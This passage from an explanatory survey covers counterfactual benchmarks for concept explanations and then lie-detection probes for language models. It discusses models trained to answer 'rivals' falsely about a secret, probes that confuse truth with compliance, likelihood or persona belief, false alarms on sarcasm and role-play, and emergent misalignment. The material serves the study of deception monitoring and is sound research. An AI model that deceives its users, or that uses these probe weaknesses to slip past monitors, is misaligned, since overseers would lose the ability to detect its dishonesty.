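On CEBaB, a language model and a crowdworker both change a few words of an existing review, so their versions share nearly all the original's wording and the classifier responds to them similarly. A matched review shares almost none of that wording. Toker and colleagues conclude that CEBaB favors methods that imitate human editors. The tweets fit this explanation too, since GPT-4 produced their answer key by editing.

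In LIBERTy, GPT-4o writes the second text from concept values recomputed with the equations. Gemini receives only the original text and a prompt describing the change, so it has to infer what else the equations would change. An edit that adds a doctorate but leaves experience and certificates unchanged gives a reasonable estimate of the doctorate's direct effect but a poor estimate of its total effect.

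This can't be the whole explanation, because matching on predicted concept values is also meant to estimate the direct effect and holds the other concepts fixed where possible. Yet its error is 0.45, compared with 0.55 for generated edits. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the training texts, the matching candidates and the answer key, while Gemini wrote the edits. The trained classifiers may respond differently to Gemini's style. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could ask GPT-4o to write the edits, or give Gemini the recomputed concept values.

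The prompt made some difference. On the CVs, asking Gemini only to change the concept gave an error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. A prompt that named the confounders and the downstream concepts improved these to 0.57 and 0.54. Toker and colleagues call it the best of their four prompts and used it in the main comparison, but two others did better in their results. The best, at 0.54 and 0.58, is supposed to keep all other concepts fixed, although its published wording says that some may need adjusting. Even this prompt did much worse than most of the matching methods.

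### How far the results carry over

The causal graphs in LIBERTy are partly invented. Toker and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because an explanation should describe the model, whether or not its training data resemble the world. This is a good defence for direct effects, but total effects depend on the graph as well as the model. If we deleted the arrow from race to education, the total effect of race on a classifier that reads only education would drop to zero, even though the classifier had not changed. LIBERTy therefore also tests how well a method captures the researchers' equations, and a different graph could change the ranking of the methods.

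Using GPT-4o to write the texts adds another complication, as the CV with the unexplained leadership claim shows. Annotators could find or infer 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the CVs. GPT-4o is also one of the five models under study, so in that case it judges texts it wrote.

Matching works better when the candidates come from the same process as the test texts, with the same writer and the same pools of templates and personas. Real CVs vary far more, and a collection of 500 may contain nobody comparable to a given applicant. In the experiment with tweets, when the candidates came from other topics, matching on predicted concept values had an average error of about 0.62, only slightly better than the 0.66 from choosing a random tweet with the target value.

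Some recent studies avoid generated text. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests explanations of clinical decisions by deleting text and checking whether the model's answer changes. Deletion adds no new claims, but it can estimate only the effect of removing information, not of replacing one value with another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses naturally occurring counterfactuals from seven domains to test whether a model's self-explanations help an observer predict its behaviour. These cases are realistic, but like matched reviews, they may differ in more than one concept. Besides being used to grade explanations, CEBaB's reviews serve as labelled data for models that infer a rating from the four aspects in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026).

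## Truth and lie probes in language models

A probe for "this statement is true" might expose a language model that gives false answers while its activations still contain the right ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed linear probes for this purpose in 2025. According to Jayabahu, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from their training data. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

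Truth is correlated with other properties of an answer, just as cars are correlated with other objects in street photographs. A true answer is usually also the most likely answer and the one the user asked for. Later studies of deceptive models found lie probes with AUROCs of about 0.37, well below chance. Jayabahu shows that a probe's training labels can produce the same result, so such scores don't establish that the models had learned to hide the truth.

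### A game with an ally and a rival

The first section introduced Jayabahu's game, in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The system prompt states the bit, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model answers with one of two letters, and every prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so no letter has a fixed meaning.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
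|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. The secret and the prescribed answer have the same label on every ally trial, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either one.

On rival trials, the two names lead to opposite scores. Let s₁ be the probe's output on a random rival trial whose secret is 1, and s₀ its output on one whose secret is 0. Then:

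AUROC(secret) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer to a rival is 1 exactly when the secret is 0, so the positive and negative examples trade places:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₀ = s₁)

When the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the secret, the probe's AUROCs for the two sum to one, because a pair of outputs in the right order for one is in the wrong order for the other, and a tie counts as half for each. Suppose the probe outputs 0.2 and 0.4 on two trials with secret 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 on two trials with secret 0. Only one of the four pairs, 0.4 and 0.3, is in the right order for the secret, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the secret and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. A "truth probe" with an AUROC near zero for the secret is therefore a nearly perfect probe for the prescribed answer.

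### Training on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu rewarded Google's Gemma-2-9B model for telling allies the truth about a secret and rivals the opposite, until it gave a false answer on every rival trial. Across three training runs, probes trained on ally trials had an average final-layer AUROC of 0.006 for the secret on rival trials, which means they ranked almost every pair of trials the wrong way round. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained the secret.

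The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels, because the mixed training set had 700 examples and the ally set only about 350. Jayabahu did not compare sets of equal size, and a smaller mixed set might have produced a less accurate probe.

A simplified model shows how the reversal can happen. Let t be the secret and p the prescribed answer, both coded as −1 or 1, so that p = t for allies and p = −t for rivals. Suppose a layer has two activations, t plus noise of variance a and p plus noise of variance b. The weights of a least-squares probe for t are then proportional to:

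ally trials only: (b, a)

equal numbers of ally and rival trials: (1, 0)

The ally-trained probe puts more weight on whichever activation is less noisy. On rival trials, its average output is proportional to (b − a)t, so the ranking reverses if the activations contain the answer more clearly than the secret. This fits Jayabahu's finding that, in the models with reversed probes, ally-trained probes ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers and reversed the ranking nearer the output. In the mixed training set, t and p are uncorrelated, and the probe gives p no weight.

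The ally-trained probes did not reverse for one Llama and one Mistral model, where their AUROCs for the secret were 0.815 and 0.969. These models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret, so about half of those answers were false. The second activation may have tracked the model's own answer instead of the prescribed one. A constant answer would not change how the probe ranked rival trials, so the ranking would depend only on the probe's weight on the secret.

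### New probes for every prompt

Jayabahu also tested Llama-3.1-8B on 15 prompts with differently worded instructions about answering rivals. A probe trained on ally trials from one prompt and kept fixed had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials from the other 14. Retraining the probe on each prompt's ally trials produced AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000.

For one prompt, the retrained and fixed probes both classified all held-out ally trials correctly, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. An analyst with only the retrained probe might have concluded that this prompt made the model hide the secret. Fixed probes can also fail, as when Jayabahu applied fixed mixed-trained probes to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the secret. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

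The harder version of the game addresses the main limitation of the original, in which the prompt states the secret. A perfect probe in the original may only be reading a copy of the prompt, which would be weak evidence about what the model takes to be true. In the harder version, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the secret is 1 if P holds fewer. Mixed-trained probes on Gemma-2-9B were at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated secret was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived rivals reliably when it had to infer the secret, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 has been shown only in the version that states it.

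### When the label is an instruction

Training on both kinds of trial requires examples of deception with known true answers. Researchers often get such examples by telling a model to be honest in half of the prompts and to lie in the other half. The label is then "the prompt asked for a lie", which may differ from "the answer is false". If d(honest) and d(lie) are the rates of false answers under the two instructions, the labels agree on this share of examples:

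agreement = ½ [1 − d(honest) + d(lie)]

If a model always obeys instructions to be honest or to lie, the instruction matches the truth or falsity of the answer in every example, so no amount of such data can separate the two labels. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave false answers 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% of the time when told to lie. The two labels agreed on 78.5% of examples, so about a fifth of the examples could distinguish an instruction to lie from a false answer.

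One of the training sets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used contains no lies. It places the same true facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the probe learns to tell the two situations apart. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that such a probe partly detects whether a scenario is related to deception.

### Fifteen personas who reject the facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests lie probes on answers that models write themselves. It uses 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with reality, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona. A language model and a manual check filtered the answers so that every assistant answer was true and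 every persona answer was false. The resulting dataset has 8,916 responses.

In these data, the system prompt reveals the label, because only false answers come after a persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which both the true and the false answer come after the persona prompt. A probe can no longer succeed by detecting the persona, but only the true answer is now out of character.

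They tested eight earlier probes, from work led by Marks, Bürger, Zou, Goldowsky-Dill, Cooney, Cundy and MacDiarmid, and added a chat version of one of them:

| Probe | Contrast in its training data |
|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger | True and false statements about cities and Spanish words |
| Marks/Bürger, chat | The same statements, given as the model's answers |
| Zou | True facts after an honest or untruthful instruction |
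| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | True facts after an honest or dishonest instruction |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | Honest and deceptive answers from characters with a motive |
| Goldowsky-Dill, self-description | "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" |
| Cooney | "Yes" and "No" to "Did you lie?" after an answer |
| Cundy | Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt |
| MacDiarmid | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" |

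### Setting truth against its correlates

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that these probes measured three correlates of truth, so they built a data set for each in which the true answer always lacks the correlate:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt describes a quiz that awards points for wrong answers and shows 16 earlier rounds, nearly all answered wrongly. The model then assigns the false answer to the next question a higher probability than the true one.
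- **Persona belief:** The prompt introduces Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and says that the answer may agree or disagree with her. The false answer is 13.
- **Compliance:** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 breaks this rule, "(13)", and the false answer follows it, "[11]". Other prompts demand round brackets, with the roles reversed.

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive examples. The last row is for a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed.

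| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger, chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
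| Goldowsky-Dill, self-description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Cooney | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe scores below chance on at least one of the three correlate tests. All except the self-description probe do so on compliance, and the self-description probe ranks every pair in the wrong order on persona belief. Exactly one answer in each compliance pair follows the rule, so a probe's AUROCs for truth and compliance sum to 1, as in the ally-and-rival game. Cundy's probe has an AUROC of 0.032 for truth and therefore 0.968 for compliance.

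The compliance test does not fully separate compliance from likelihood, because an answer that breaks an explicit rule is probably also an unlikely one. But likelihood can't explain every failure, since Cooney's probe scored 1.000 on the likelihood test and only 0.141 on compliance. The likelihood test also has a weakness, because its prompts state the correct answer to each question. A probe could pass by checking whether the answer matches the prompt, much like a probe that reads a copy of the secret bit.

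The pattern is less uniform in the Gemma models. The role-play probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Gemma 4 and Cundy's probe on Gemma 3 both scored above chance on all three correlate tests. Cooney's probe on Gemma 4 scored at least 0.990 on all three tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Something other than the three tested correlates must have caused its errors, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain.

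### Adding true answers that disobey

The new probe builds on the chat version of the Marks/Bürger probe, which learns from affirmative and negated statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia". Von Klinski and colleagues added a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements, and a third format, in which the system prompt demands a fixed wrong answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes" and "No" as answers and label "Yes" as true, although it disobeys the prompt. Of the probability shared by the two answers, the models assigned more than 99% to the demanded wrong one, so the true answer was very unlikely.

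An ablation on Llama shows what each change contributed:

| Version of the probe | Both answers after the persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original Marks/Bürger | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Reads the marker that ends the message | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Also uses chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Also learns from demanded wrong answers | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Also includes chemical elements | 0.976 | 1.000 |

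Reading the activations at a different position produced most of the improvement on personas. The demanded wrong answers removed most of the remaining errors on personas and produced all of the improvement on compliance.

Von Klinski and colleagues admit that the perfect scores on the correlate tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove those correlates. The persona results are stronger evidence because the training data contain no personas. With both answers after the persona prompt, their probe scored 0.988 on Gemma 4 but 0.900 on Gemma 3, below the 0.934 of Cundy's probe. Its lowest score on any persona was 0.693, on Gemma 3 with a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

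### Sarcasm, recitals and translations

A lie detector should also ignore false statements that aren't meant to deceive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with two of the original Goldowsky-Dill probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on instructions and the other on role-play. They asked the model for sarcastic answers, for wrong answers as a game, and for answers in the character of an alien or a medieval peasant. They also asked it to recite, paraphrase or translate a deceptive line. In one recitation, the model played an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

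Gupta and colleagues labelled all of these responses honest, so every response that a probe flagged counted as a false positive. Both probes had false positive rates between 87% and 100% for sarcasm, the wrong-answer game and recitals, and below 36% for the alien, paraphrases and translations. For the medieval peasant, the rate was 96% with the role-play probe and 4% with the instruction probe.

These rates don't contradict the original AUROCs of 0.96 and above, which came from different data. A false positive rate also depends on the analyst's alarm threshold, which doesn't affect AUROC because AUROC depends only on the ranking. But an analyst who relied on the original figures would have wrongly concluded that an actor was lying in almost every rehearsal.

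The probes also can't be merely recognising deceptive wording, because they should then have reacted to paraphrases about as strongly as to recitals. Falsehood can't fully explain their reactions either, because the instruction probe rarely reacted to the peasant, whose published example is the false claim that human eyes can see evil spirits. The low rate for the alien is harder to interpret, because its published example, that Russia is the largest country, is true. Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other probes, training data or models.

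### Why breaking a correlation works like randomisation

In a clinical trial, a coin flip can decide which patients get a drug. Like the gym lottery in the section on instruments, the coin is independent of the patients' other traits, including those that nobody recorded. In the ally-and-rival game, a program draws the secret at random, which makes it independent of everything that comes before it. But the prescribed answer depends on the secret, so randomising the secret alone leaves the two correlated. The program therefore also draws the speaker at random. Across ally and rival trials together, the prescribed answer then matches the secret only half the time, so a mixed-trained probe gains nothing on average from tracking that answer. Because the letters change too, the probe also gains nothing on average from tracking the symbol in which the model answers.

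The demanded wrong answers in von Klinski and colleagues' training data work on the same principle but do not remove the correlation entirely. They make up a third of the data. In the other two thirds, the prompt asks for a fact, so truth and compliance agree. With equal numbers of true and false answers, their correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The section on image probes gave the weights for a concept measured with noise of variance σ² and a correlate measured perfectly, (1 − ρ², ρσ²). For σ² = 1, these are:

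| Correlation in the training data | Weight on truth | Weight on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

So even imperfect balancing greatly reduces the weight on the correlate. The new probe's perfect score on compliance suggests that little of that weight remained in practice, as expected if the activations encoded the truth with little noise.

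Researchers cannot randomly assign whether a given statement is true, as they can assign treatments in a clinical trial. A designer of probe data can make "Krasnodar is in Russia" false by replacing "Russia" with "South Africa", but the new statement also contains different words and describes a less familiar combination. Balancing truth against compliance does not remove these other differences. Random assignment protects against unknown confounders, so without it the designer has to think of each correlate of truth and construct exceptions to it.

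Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a truth probe trained only on affirmative statements partly measures whether a statement is affirmative or negated, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates this from truth. Truth and compliance were still aligned in the expanded data, and the resulting Marks/Bürger probe scored 0.070 on the compliance test two years later. Cooney's result on Gemma 4 suggests that at least one more correlate needs to be separated from truth in the same way.

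### Measuring a concept and using it

Even a probe trained on well-balanced data can't show whether the model uses the truth. Jayabahu tested whether it does by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the model's activations. In trials where the secret was 1, adding the mixed-trained direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

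In a model instructed to deceive rivals, the same kind of intervention moved the share of truthful answers on trials with rivals between 37% and 52%. With the ally-trained direction, the range was 16% to 93%. The ally-trained probe measured the secret less reliably, but its direction had more influence on the answers. In a reward-trained Qwen model, a stronger push along the mixed-trained direction raised the share of truthful answers to 57%.

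These results don't show whether the models use the secret. The intervention adds the same amount on every trial, so it may only push the model towards answering "1", which is the true answer whenever the secret is 1. Erasing the direction is an alternative, but it can damage correlated features as well. Gupta and colleagues accept probe accuracy as evidence of a correlation, but for a claim about what causes a model's behaviour, they require an intervention that changes the behaviour as predicted, as well as tests of other explanations.

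### What counts as a belief under role-play

If a model playing a medieval peasant makes a false claim about medicine, Gupta and colleagues would label the answer honest, because the character's limited knowledge explains it, while von Klinski and colleagues would label it a lie. The role-play probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues flagged 96% of the peasant's answers. It therefore looks like a failure in the first study but fairly successful in the second, where its AUROC was 0.941.

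Philosophers commonly define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the disagreement is about whose beliefs count. Von Klinski and colleagues use the default assistant's beliefs because a false answer can mislead a user whether or not the model is playing a role. They define these beliefs as the position the assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and they checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. The risk of misleading users justifies an alarm for false content, but it does not show that the model intended to deceive, which is what Gupta and colleagues want a deception probe to detect.

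Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that the behaviour of chatbots is best understood as role-play. On this view, the default assistant is one more character, and its beliefs are no more the model's own than any other character's. Chalmers has since distinguished between a model that only plays a role and one that has realised it, so that the character's outlook has in some sense become the model's.

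*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looked for this difference in the activations. It used "belief" as shorthand for a combination of probe scores and behaviour, without claiming that models literally have beliefs. The models took on personas such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. The researchers measured how far training moved the probe scores of such falsehoods, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model assert each falsehood, told it that many experts disagree, and recorded whether it stood by the claim.

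In Llama 3.3 70B, training on 300 in-character answers shifted the probe's readings on the falsehoods by only 0.05, and the model defended 14% of the falsehoods. Open Character Training, a more thorough method, shifted the readings by 0.12, and the model defended 62%. Prompting alone also made the model adopt the personas with little change in the probe's readings.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in the test. They conclude that ordinary role-play changes a model's statements more than what it represents as true, while deeper training can change both.

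That conclusion depends on what the probe measures. It was trained on plain true and false statements, as the original Marks/Bürger probe was, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. The Marks/Bürger probe's AUROC of 0.628 on personas in the same model adds to the doubt. But the two studies used different layers. Sturgeon and colleagues used layer 56, where their probe also worked on statements in chat format (AUROC 0.92), and found that it performed at chance in layers 24 to 30. Von Klinski and colleagues used the Marks/Bürger probe at layer 18, which may account for some of its poor performance.

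The behavioural test provides separate evidence that partly agrees with the probe. Models more often defended falsehoods that had higher probe scores, although the correlation was only 0.21. Von Klinski and colleagues raise a different objection, that the statements in the probe test came from the user, so the model was reading them and might never have asserted them itself.

Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe can't show whose beliefs matter either, because they discarded every question the default assistant got wrong. "True" and "believed by the default assistant" therefore have identical labels throughout their persona data, just like the secret and the prescribed answer on ally trials. Separating them would require questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong. On those questions, a probe for the assistant's beliefs should score the wrong answer higher, while a probe for truth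 should score the right answer higher.
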